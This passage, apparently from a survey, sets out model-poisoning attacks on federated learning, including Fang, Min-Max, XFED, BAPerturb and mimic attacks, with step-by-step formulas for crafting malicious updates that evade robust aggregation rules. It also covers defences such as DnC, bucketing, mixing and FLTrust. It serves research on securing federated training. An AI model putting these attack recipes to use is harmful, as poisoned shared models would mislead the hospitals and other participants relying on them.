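
The attacker also checks whether the attack is working by comparing the signs of the global model's total change over recent rounds with the signs of its own updates. If the server were filtering out all the malicious updates, about half the signs would match by chance. For a model with a million weights, the standard deviation of that count is 500, so even 502,000 matches would be strong evidence that the attack is working. If the number of matches is no better than chance, the attacker reduces the size of its updates.

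Xie, Fang and Gong reported that PoisonedFL broke eight defences on five datasets and did more damage than seven earlier attacks. They also tried defences designed against it and successfully adapted the attack to them. A random direction does damage because the model keeps moving along it, away from any good solution, though it is not especially harmful in a single round.

A common argument for filters is that a perturbation small enough to go undetected is also less likely to affect the global model much. Shome and Eiers (2026) make this argument in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, which proposes compressing each update and measuring the distortion, since honest and crafted updates may respond differently. The argument is reasonable for one round. Over thousands of rounds, it holds only if the perturbations cancel or the honest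 clients can undo them, and an attacker who keeps to one direction is trying to prevent both.

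## Updates optimised to pass a robust aggregation rule

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* applies the same formula whatever aggregation rule the server uses. An attacker who knows the rule can do more damage by testing candidate updates against it locally and sending the most harmful one that it accepts. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) formulated this search as an optimisation problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*.

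Without an attack, the server would compute some aggregate A, which raises some weights and lowers others. Let sⱼ be 1 if weight j would rise and −1 if it would fall. The attacker replaces the updates of its f clients, so that the server computes a different aggregate A′. It chooses the replacements to maximise

s₁(A₁ − A′₁) + s₂(A₂ − A′₂) + … + s_d(A_d − A′_d)

where d is the number of weights. A term is positive when the attack holds a weight back or reverses its change. Fang and colleagues also tried to maximise the plain distance between A and A′. That worked against Krum, but it did much less damage to the trimmed mean and the median.

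### The largest step that Krum accepts

Krum selects a single update, so the attacker has to make it select a crafted one. Fang and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only updates of the form −λs, which move every weight by the same amount λ against its honest direction. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which count as very close neighbours. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its total distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. Since 19 of these are copies, the crafted update has to be close to only 59 of the 80 honest ones.

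The attacker then looks for the largest λ that Krum accepts. It cannot exceed

√(S / ((n − 2f − 1)d)) + M/√d

where S is the lowest Krum score among the honest updates, counting only honest neighbours, and M is the length of the longest honest update. The attacker starts from this limit and halves λ until Krum selects the crafted update, or gives up when λ falls below 0.00001.

In an earlier example, six honest clients sent 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and Krum returned −0.1 when three malicious clients sent that value. Krum would accept any value down to almost −0.22. Here S is 0.106 and M is 0.5, so the limit is 0.73. The search tries 0.73 and 0.37, which Krum rejects, and stops at 0.18, which Krum accepts. Because the search halves the value each time, it may miss the largest one that works.

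This attacker sees every honest update. Fang and colleagues call this full knowledge and consider it of limited relevance in practice. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only its own clients. It averages the updates these clients would have sent if honest and uses the signs of the average to estimate s. It then runs Krum on those updates plus the crafted one. If Krum does not select the crafted update for any λ, the attacker adds copies of it until Krum does.

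### Pushing the trimmed mean and the median

Attacking these two rules requires no search. If a weight would rise without the attack, the malicious clients all send values just below the smallest honest value, and if it would fall, they send values just above the largest. Fang and colleagues proved that this maximises the attack's objective.

Suppose the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send 0.8. The trimmed mean discards the two lowest values, which are both malicious, and the two highest, which are both honest. It averages the rest to 0.97, compared with an honest average of 1.04. Although the malicious values are discarded, they lower the result because the server also discards two honest values at the other end. Sending −100 would have the same effect but would be easier to notice.

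With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each weight from the clients it controls and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If 80 honest values follow a normal distribution, the probability that the malicious values lie beyond all of them is between 90% and 99.8%. Guessing the direction is harder. In a test on MNIST, the attacker was right for 72% of weights with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

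### Error rates under the Fang attacks

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client took one training step in every round. For MNIST, half of each digit's examples went to one group of ten clients, which made the data moderately heterogeneous. The server set its rules using the number of malicious clients, which a real operator would not know.

The table gives the share of test images that neural networks misclassified. CH-MNIST contains eight classes of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer.

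| Data and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Krum did worst, probably because it adopts one client's update whole. On Fashion-MNIST, its error rose from 16% to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The attacks did less damage on a small set of breast cancer records with 30 features, where attacks with partial knowledge raised the error from 2–3% to 14–17%. In these experiments, full knowledge added at most nine percentage points to the error, so an attacker often loses little by not seeing honest updates. The gap was wider in a variant where the server kept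 the most accurate global model from all of training, with the median's error on MNIST reaching 11% under partial knowledge and 32% under full knowledge.

The attacks were weaker against a rule they were not designed for. In tests with logistic regression on MNIST, the Krum attack raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%. The trimmed-mean attack raised the median's error from 13% to 20% but did not affect Krum. Keeping the rule secret would therefore have given some protection against these attacks. The attacks became effective on MNIST only when more than 10–15% of clients were malicious.

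Fang and colleagues ran an optimised data poisoning method for ten days on a GPU to make 240 poisoned examples. Under the trimmed mean, these examples raised the error from 12% to only 13%, while model poisoning with partial knowledge raised it to 27%.

### Attacks that do not need to know the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), judged the Fang attack far from optimal even against Krum. Their own attacks start from the average of the honest updates, Δ̄, or an estimate of it from the attacker's own clients. Each malicious client sends

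Δ̄ + γp

where p is a harmful direction and γ sets how far to move along it. The direction can be the opposite of Δ̄, the opposite of its signs, or the negative of each weight's standard deviation, as in *A Little Is Enough*. The attacker tries these and keeps the most damaging. If it knows the aggregation rule, it looks for the largest γ at which the rule still accepts the update.

If it does not know the rule, it relies on the fact that robust rules distrust updates that are far from the others. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for this case. Min-Max uses the largest γ for which the malicious update Δ_m satisfies

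max over i of ‖Δ_m − Δᵢ‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖

where i and j range over the honest clients. The malicious update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the total squared distance to that of the most distant honest client:

sum over i of ‖Δ_m − Δᵢ‖² ≤ max over i of (sum over j of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²)

This simplifies to requiring that the malicious update be no farther from the honest average than the farthest honest update is.

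Suppose a model has two weights and four honest clients send (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Their average is (1, 0), so the opposite direction is (−1, 0) and the malicious update is (1 − γ, 0). The largest distance between two honest updates is 4. The attacker can find γ for Min-Max by repeated bisection:

1. It tries γ = 4, which gives (−3, 0). This is a distance of 5 from (2, 0), so the attacker lowers γ.
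2. It tries γ = 2, which gives (−1, 0). The largest distance is 3, so it raises γ.
3. It tries γ = 3, which gives (−2, 0). The largest distance is exactly 4, so any larger γ would fail.

Min-Sum allows only γ = 2, because the farthest honest updates are 2 away from the average. If one malicious client joins the four honest ones, the Min-Max update moves the plain average from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0), and the Min-Sum update moves it to (0.6, 0).

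Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, with attackers who could not see honest updates. The Fang attack reduced accuracy by 11.8% and *A Little Is Enough* by 30.0%. Their new attack designed for a known aggregation rule reduced it by 45.6%, and their attacks that did not use the rule reduced it by 44.5%, so keeping the rule secret gave the server almost no protection in this experiment.

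The result may depend on how long clients train before reporting. If p is the opposite of the honest average, the malicious update equals

−(γ/‖Δ̄‖ − 1) · Δ̄

so it points backwards only if γ is greater than the length of Δ̄. In the example, had the honest updates been equally spread but averaged (10, 0), Min-Max would have sent (7, 0), which still helps training. With 20% of clients malicious, plain averaging stops making progress only when γ is at least five times the length of Δ̄. *FedReview* (2024) reports that γ is too small in practical federated learning, where clients take many local steps, and that Min-Max and Min-Sum fail there even without a defence. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe clients that send a gradient from a single batch, which is noisier and leaves the attacker more room.

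### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). They reasoned that a malicious update can do much harm only if it deviates strongly along some direction, and that this deviation should show up in the variation among updates. The server

1. reduces the number of dimensions, since a full analysis of millions of weights would be too expensive;
2. finds the direction along which the updates vary most (the top singular direction);
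3. projects each update onto this direction;
4. removes a fixed share of the updates, those with the largest projections, and averages the rest.

In the example with Min-Max, the five updates are (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0). Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 9.2 in the first coordinate and 8 in the second, so the server projects the updates onto the first. The malicious update, (−2, 0), is furthest from the mean in that coordinate, and removing it leaves the average of the honest updates.

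DnC does not remove the update with Min-Sum's smaller deviation. With (−1, 0) in place of (−2, 0), the squared deviations sum to 5.2 in the first coordinate and still 8 in the second. The server therefore looks for outliers along the second coordinate and removes an honest client, (1, 2) or (1, −2). The first coordinate of the result is then 0.5, half the honest average. An attacker can thus evade DnC by deviating less in the harmful direction than honest clients do in another.

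Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built an attack against DnC, and it was the most damaging to DnC of the attacks they tested on their three IID datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss of accuracy under DnC from any attack, including this one, was 6.1% with the AlexNet neural network and 6.3% with VGG11, compared with 36.8% and 32.5% for earlier rules. On Purchase, a dataset of customer purchases, it was 1.8%, compared with 11.6%. DnC's theoretical guarantee requires honest clients to have identically distributed data. On FEMNIST, where they do not, DnC's clearest advantage over earlier rules was against attackers who could not see honest updates.

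Later attacks did far more damage. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues reported a test error of 85% under DnC on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, and 57% with an older one that perturbs a small set of weights. They used a different network and a larger federation than DnC's designers did, so their figures do not contradict the earlier results, but they show how little those results carried over.

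### Attackers who cannot communicate

Most of these attacks assume that malicious clients pool their honest updates and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that this is hard to do on phones. If an attack needs 20% of a million clients, the attacker has to keep 200,000 devices in contact, and a firewall may detect the traffic. They designed an attack that the same malware can run on each phone independently.

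Each malicious client trains honestly to obtain an update Δᵢ and then sends

Δᵢ − μ · Δᵢ/‖Δᵢ‖

which is its own update moved back by a distance μ. If Δᵢ has length 2 and μ is 5, the client sends −1.5Δᵢ. Honest updates have something in common, so the malicious clients push in roughly the same direction without any agreement.

To choose μ, the client takes the median change in each weight of the global model over the last eight rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. For example, if a weight changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 in five rounds, the median is 0.2, the median absolute deviation is 0.1, and the result is 0.6. μ is the length of the vector of these results for all the weights. Changes in the global model are meant to indicate how much variation the server accepts, although the median and the trimmed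 mean may accept much less than the clients send.

The table gives the loss of accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. The FLTrust rule compares each update with one the server computes on a small trusted dataset. The malicious clients in the Fang, Min-Max and *A Little Is Enough* attacks shared their updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | Fang | *A Little Is Enough* |
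|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 5.0 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 34.1 | not run | 11.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 | not run | 7.4 |

Against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, XFED was about as strong as the coordinated attacks, which shows that coordination is not essential. It was much stronger than them against defences such as FLAME, which remove whole updates as outliers and average the rest, so an update that avoids removal has its full effect. XFED also worked with fewer malicious clients. In a simulation with 10,000 clients and the purchase data, 5% of clients reduced accuracy by 22 points under SignGuard, another defence of this kind.

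The general finding is plausible, but the exact margins over older attacks are not reliable. All but one of the datasets were IID by default, and clients took one local step per round, which favours attacks that rely on honest updates having a common direction. Mouri and colleagues describe how they chose FLTrust's trusted data, but do not describe tuning the other defences to the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, they report the same figures, to two decimal places, for several older attacks on two different neural networks, which independent runs would be very unlikely to produce. In another test, multiplying the deviation by 100 instead of four cut the reported damage to plain averaging from 81 points to 10, although averaging filters nothing and a larger deviation should do more harm.

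### Staying at the edge of what the server accepts

BAPerturb, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, is based on the idea that every defence sets a boundary around acceptable updates. Some rules set a hard boundary, either using or discarding each update, while others gradually reduce the weight of suspicious updates. The attacker adapts to the type of boundary, so it needs to know roughly which defence is in use.

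The attacker uses the last change in the global model to estimate the centre of the honest updates. Against a rule with a hard boundary, it looks for a starting update that points within a set angle of this centre but is at least a set distance away, then flips the signs of some positive and some negative entries. Against a gradual rule, it uses an S-shaped curve to model how updates lose weight, and starts from an update near a chosen point on that curve.

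Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 on Fashion-MNIST, with 10% taking part in each of 2,000 rounds. They tested seven attacks against thirteen aggregation rules, including plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the BAPerturb attack raised the test error to 90%, the same as random guessing, under seven of the rules. The error reached only 18% under FLAME and 20% under RoseAgg, a rule designed against coordinated attackers.

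Older attacks sometimes did better. Under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, Min-Max raised the error to 90% and BAPerturb to 46%. The damage from Min-Max depended on the setting. Against plain averaging, it left an error of only 5% on MNIST, where clients trained for two passes over their data, but 52% on CIFAR-10, where they trained for five. These results partly support and partly contradict the objection in *FedReview*.

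The fairness of the test is hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious but don't give the exact share, so readers can't compare their error rates with results for 20% malicious clients. They also adapt their own attack to each type of defence but describe no similar tuning of the older attacks or the defences.

### Why a defence needs an attack built for it

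The same CIFAR-10 results show that testing against a single attack can make a vulnerable rule look like a successful defence. Eleven of the thirteen rules had an error of about 15% or less under at least one of the seven attacks, but all thirteen had an error above 43% under another.

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers usually test defences in isolation, against few attacks and under inconsistent conditions. Testing against more published attacks helps, but those attacks were designed for earlier rules. In an adaptive test, the attacker simulates the new rule with its real settings and searches for the most harmful update that passes, as Fang and colleagues did for Krum. The search should also vary the update's direction and size together, since DnC may miss a smaller update in a direction it detects at a larger size.

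Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think that an attacker who knows the rule and sees every honest update is useful for testing but has little practical significance. A second test, in which the attacker cannot see the honest updates, can show how much of the damage remains. In most of the Fang experiments with neural networks, more than half of the damage remained.

Passing an adaptive test does not prove a defence secure, because the defence's designers may have built a weak attack. DnC passed an adaptive test built by its own designers. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced another attack, Trapsetter, which reduced accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier attacks, and concluded that nobody should regard existing defences as secure.

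Recommendations also need to be treated with care. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence that removes the updates that most increase the loss on 100 held-out examples. It brought the trimmed mean's error under attack back from 23% to 12% but left Krum's at 58%, even though they had designed the attacks for the underlying rules, not the defence. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust because it withstood every attack they tried, but none of those attacks used knowledge of FLTrust. The result therefore does not show how it would fare against an attacker who designs updates to match the server's trusted one.

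## What different data across honest clients make impossible

Suppose ten clients each report a change to a single weight. Three report 1 and seven report 0, and the server knows that three of the ten may be malicious. If the malicious clients are the three that reported 1, the honest average is 0. If they are three of the seven that reported 0, the honest clients sent three 1s and four 0s, which average 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its estimate of the honest average will be off by at least 3/14, about 0.21, in one of them.

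This error comes from differences among honest clients, so a better aggregation rule cannot remove it. If honest clients always sent the same number, the second case could not occur and the server could safely output 0. Client momentum does not help either, because a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates every round, and an attacker can do the same.

The example also shows why no rule's robustness coefficient κ can be below f/(n − 2f). κ bounds a rule's squared error as a multiple of the variance of the honest updates. In the first case the honest variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. In the second case an output of 0 has a squared error of 9/49, and the honest variance is 12/49. κ must therefore be at least 3/4, which is f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 3.

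### Measuring how much honest clients differ

Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient of client i's loss at the weights w, computed on all its data, and let ḡ(w) be the average of these gradients over the n − f honest clients. Many analyses assume that some constant G satisfies, for every w,

(1/(n − f)) · (sum over honest i of ‖gᵢ(w) − ḡ(w)‖²) ≤ G²

This assumption fails even for simple problems. Suppose two honest clients fit one weight w by least squares. The first client's loss is w²/2, and the second's does not depend on w. Their gradients are w and 0, so the variance is w²/4. Since w can be any size, no constant G bounds this variance for every w.

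Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, adopted a weaker condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which replaces the right-hand side with

G² + B²‖ḡ(w)‖²

At the honest clients' best model, ḡ is zero, so G limits how much the clients disagree there, while B limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that point. In the least-squares example, ‖ḡ(w)‖² is also w²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

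For convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is always large enough. L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss, and μ measures how steeply the average loss rises around its minimum. If L_max is five times μ, B² is 9, though a smaller value may be enough for a particular federation.

### The smallest possible error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned the ambiguity into a lower bound for the case B = 0. They gave f of the n clients the loss μw²/2 − G√(n/f)·w and the rest the loss μw²/2. If all n clients are honest, the best weight is G√(f/n)/μ. If the f clients are malicious and only behave as though they had that loss, the best weight is 0. Any algorithm must return the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it misses by at least half the distance. The resulting error in the loss is at least of order

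(f/n) · G²/μ

More rounds do not reduce this error, and neither does a record of what each client has sent.

Allouah and colleagues extended the bound to B > 0. Suppose that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that G > 0, and that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex. They proved that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

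The first condition gives the breakdown point, the share of malicious clients beyond which no guarantee is possible. It is the familiar one half when B = 0 and falls quickly as B grows:

| B | Breakdown point | Largest f if n = 10 | Largest f if n = 100 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) if n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 33 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
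| 3 | 1/11 | 0 | 9 | no guarantee |

With B = 2 and 100 clients, raising the number of malicious clients from 10 to 16 multiplies the minimum error by 16.

A simplified version of the proof uses ten clients, three of which are malicious. Three clients have the loss (α/2)(w − z)², three have (α/2)w², and the other four have a loss that does not depend on w. The best model for the honest clients is z if the clients with (α/2)w² are malicious, and 0 if the clients with (α/2)(w − z)² are malicious. The remaining four clients are honest in both cases, but their constant losses do not favour either model.

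The error then depends on how far z can be from 0. When the best model is 0, three honest gradients equal αw and four equal 0, so their variance is 4/3 times the square of their average, whatever w is. The same ratio holds in the other case, with w − z in place of w. If B² is 4/3 or more, z can be any distance from 0 without violating the condition, so the error has no limit. The breakdown formula gives 1/(2 + 4/3) = 0.3, which is the malicious share in the example. If B² is smaller, the four flat losses must curve slightly, which brings the two best models closer together, and G limits the distance between them.

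For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, a similar bound applies to the squared length of the honest average gradient, with 1/4 in place of 1/(8μ). All these bounds describe the worst case. Some set of honest clients with these values of G and B would defeat any algorithm, but a particular federation may be much easier to protect.

### Copying an honest client

Many robust aggregation rules estimate or select a typical update, but when clients' data differ, there may not be one. Suppose ten honest clients each report a change to one weight, six reporting −1 and four reporting +1. The average is −0.2, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, the same value they would return without the four +1 updates.

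Karimireddy and colleagues compared plain averaging with robust aggregation rules on unbalanced MNIST data, with no malicious clients. When the data were sorted so that each client held only a few kinds of digit, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. When the same data were spread evenly across clients, all the robust rules reached at least 97.7%. Larger batches do not fix the problem, because they reduce the noise in each client's gradient but not the differences between clients.

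The mimic attack exploits this weakness. Every malicious client sends an exact copy of one honest client's update, so no filter can reject the copies as abnormal without also rejecting the original. In the opening example, three malicious clients that copy one of the honest 0s produce exactly the reports that the server cannot interpret. To choose whom to copy, the attacker

1. watches the honest updates for about one pass over the data;
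2. finds the direction along which they vary most;
3. picks the honest client whose updates go furthest along that direction;
4. copies that client's update in every later round.

Karimireddy and colleagues tried the attack on sorted MNIST data with 25 clients, five of them malicious. Accuracy was 92.7% under plain averaging, 91.5% under centred clipping, 78.9% under the geometric median, 64.3% under the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% under Krum. When clients had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule.

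The attacker has to see honest updates, but malicious clients might achieve much the same without eavesdropping if they all train normally on the same unusual dataset.

Differences between clients' data can also hide backdoors. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, limited the number of classes each client held and made half the clients in each round malicious. Backdoors succeeded less often as the data became more uneven, but the attackers regained much of their success by putting their doctored examples in the last batches of local training. Honest clients with few classes also overfitted (learned peculiarities of their own examples), and their updates came to resemble malicious ones, so defences that look for unusually skewed updates had trouble telling them apart.

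### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a step that makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server

1. shuffles the n updates at random;
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each;
3. averages the updates in each bucket;
4. applies the robust rule to the n/s averages.

In the example with six clients at −1 and four at +1, each bucket of two averages −1, 0 or +1. The median of the five bucket averages is 0 in about 95% of shuffles, much closer to the true average of −0.2 than the median without buckets, which is −1. In the other 5%, every client is paired with one that has the same value, and the median is still −1.

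Averaging s honest updates reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. But one malicious update corrupts its whole bucket's average, so the malicious share of the inputs can also grow by a factor of s. With ten clients, three of them malicious, and buckets of two, the attacker may corrupt three of the five averages and so control their median.

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest bucket size s that keeps the share of malicious inputs within what the rule tolerates. If 10% of clients are malicious, the geometric median allows buckets of four, since at most 40% of the buckets then contain a malicious update. Krum allows only buckets of two, because their proof for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the inputs to be malicious. They proved that, with bucketing, the expected squared error of both rules is of order (f/n)ρ², which is the best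 possible order, where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates.

In practice, buckets of two client updates were sufficient, even where that size exceeded the theoretical limit. Under the mimic attack, they raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum's only to 53.2%.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing depends on a favourable random shuffle, and Allouah and colleagues argued in *Fixing by Mixing* that this weakens its worst-case protection. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule.

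In the same example, suppose the server allows for one malicious client, so each group has nine members. A client at −1 is grouped with the other five at −1 and three at +1, so the group's average is −1/3. A client at +1 is grouped with the other three at +1 and five at −1, so the group's average is −1/9. The median of the ten mixed values is −1/3, so the error is 0.13, compared with 0.8 without mixing.

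Mixing cannot resolve the ambiguity in the opening example. With f = 3, the seven 0s stay at 0 and the three 1s become 3/7, so the median is still 0. If the 1s came from honest clients and three of the 0s from malicious ones, the honest average is 3/7, and the server is wrong by that amount.

The server has to compare every pair of updates, so its work grows with n²d, as it does for Krum. If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues proved that the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

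8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For κ = 1 and one malicious client among 100, this is 0.16, a large improvement. For ten malicious clients it is 1.8, which is worse than the original κ. The proof supports mixing only when malicious clients are rare, but the experiments showed gains with a much higher share of malicious clients.

Those experiments used 17 clients, four of them malicious, with very uneven MNIST data and five attacks. Under the attack that hurt it most, the geometric median reached 57.9% accuracy alone, 39.8% with bucketing and 75.3% with mixing, compared with 98% for training without attackers. Under *A Little Is Enough*, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, so they may overstate how well all the methods perform.

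### Between the guarantees and the limit

A method that reached the theoretical limit would tolerate any malicious share below 1/(2 + B²). The convergence proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* comes close to this. If the clients send exact gradients and the server uses a rule with κB² < 1, the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over the rounds, approaches at most

κG²/(1 − κB²)

as training goes on. A rule with the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would match the limit exactly, but Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule. Mixing gives an error of the best possible order but a lower breakdown point. With one malicious client among 100, the limit allows any B² below 98. For a rule whose κ is 0.16 after mixing, the proof covers B² only up to about 6.

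Bounds on κ from Bareilles and colleagues show that tighter estimates of κ for Krum and Multi-Krum could not fully close this gap. With ten malicious clients among 100, Krum's κ is at least 1.2, so the convergence proof cannot cover Krum when B² exceeds 0.83, while the limit for all methods is 8. Multi-Krum's κ is at least 0.5, so the proof cannot cover Multi-Krum when B² exceeds 2. Closing the gap would take a better rule or a different proof.

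Experiments also suggest that the classical breakdown point of one half is too optimistic when clients' data differ. Allouah and colleagues trained a single-layer model on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and one to nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They combined mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, though shortcomings of the rules could also have caused the failures.

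In a second experiment, on a least-squares task with 20 honest clients, they compared the measured error with the theoretical bound. Both rose similarly as they added malicious clients. But once more than a quarter of clients were malicious, the bound exceeded the loss before training, so it gave no useful guarantee. They attributed this to loose constants in the proof.

Large models may avoid the lower bound. If a model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, all the honest gradients are zero at the same point and G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge to that point despite malicious clients. In their experiments, B² fell as the network got wider. But their proof requires B² < 1/(60c · f/n), where c is at least 16 for the geometric median with bucketing. With 1% of clients malicious, B² would have to be below about 0.1. The proof also covers only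 the honest clients' training loss, and a backdoor on inputs that no honest client holds would not change that loss.

### What unusual honest clients lose

An aggregation rule that gives less weight to outliers also gives less weight to honest clients with unusual data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this in three small medical federations from FLamby, a benchmark that keeps each hospital's or region's real data separate. Four hospitals predicted heart disease, six regions predicted breast cancer survival, and six centres classified skin lesions. The study compared eight aggregation rules in 54,214 training runs, usually with 20 random seeds per setting. It has a single author and trained only linear models, some on features from a pretrained network.

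Clients whose updates lay furthest from the rest lost influence, and these were not always the smallest clients. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, had only 0.49 of an equal share of influence under the median, yet average accuracy was slightly higher than under plain averaging. In the skin lesion data, the largest centre held 53.4% of the training images but had only 0.48 of an equal share under the median. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. However, the smallest centre's own accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median. Unweighted centred clipping avoided most of these losses, staying within 0.2 points of plain averaging in two of the federations and doing better in the third.

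Weighting clients by the size of their data let the largest skin centre determine the whole model, because the weighted median follows any client with more than half the weight. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. Each of the five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation.

Malkani also measured the damage from an attack separately from the loss of the attacker's honest data. For each attack, a matching run left the attacker out and gave the remaining hospitals the same training batches. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack, while the weighted median lost 11.4 points from the missing data and 25.1 from the attack. When the largest heart hospital attacked, the unweighted median lost 19.1 points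 from the missing data and nothing from the attack. A defence can block an attacker completely and still leave a much worse model, because the other hospitals cannot replace the attacker's patient data.

Attacks hidden among the differences between honest clients can also mainly harm one client. In the heart disease data, a malicious hospital shifted each weight by one standard deviation, as in *A Little Is Enough*. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital hardly changed under plain averaging but fell by 9.5 points under the median.

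Small federations have few ways to soften these effects. Bucketing requires more than 2f buckets. Four clients are too few for this, and six clients with one attacker leave only three buckets. Another option is to let clients have different models. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four aircraft operators whose engines had different kinds of fault. Each operator kept its own final layers and shared only the rest of the network. This closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between training alone and training on pooled data, but did not stop a backdoor that hid impending engine failures. The backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging and 2.8% when the server also applied Krum to the shared layers, which slightly reduced accuracy. However, Krum's guarantee does not cover four clients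 with one attacker, so the result shows resistance only to the attacks in the study.

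## Trusted data, clustering and the detection of malicious clients

In the earlier example, where three of ten clients report a change of 1 and the rest report 0, the server cannot tell from the reports alone whether the honest average is 0 or 3/7. If it also trained on a few examples of its own and got a change of 0.4, 3/7 would be much more plausible. Some defences give the server clean data for this purpose. Others assume that malicious clients resemble one another, or that honest clients do. Still others compare each client with its own past behaviour.

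### A reference update from clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed that the operator collect about 100 clean training examples, which they call the root dataset. They give the example of Google, whose employees typed on Gboard to create such data. In every round the server

1. trains the global model on the root dataset, as a client would, which gives a reference update Δ₀;
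2. measures the cosine of the angle between each client's update and Δ₀, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction;
3. uses this cosine as the client's trust score tᵢ, but replaces negative values with 0;
4. rescales every update to the length of Δ₀;
5. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

The result is

(t₁Δ̃₁ + … + tₙΔ̃ₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ),  where Δ̃ᵢ = (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ

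Suppose a model has two weights, the reference update is (2, 0), and four clients respond:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Honest | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Malicious | (−30, 40) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Malicious | (28, −96) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (0.56, −1.92) |

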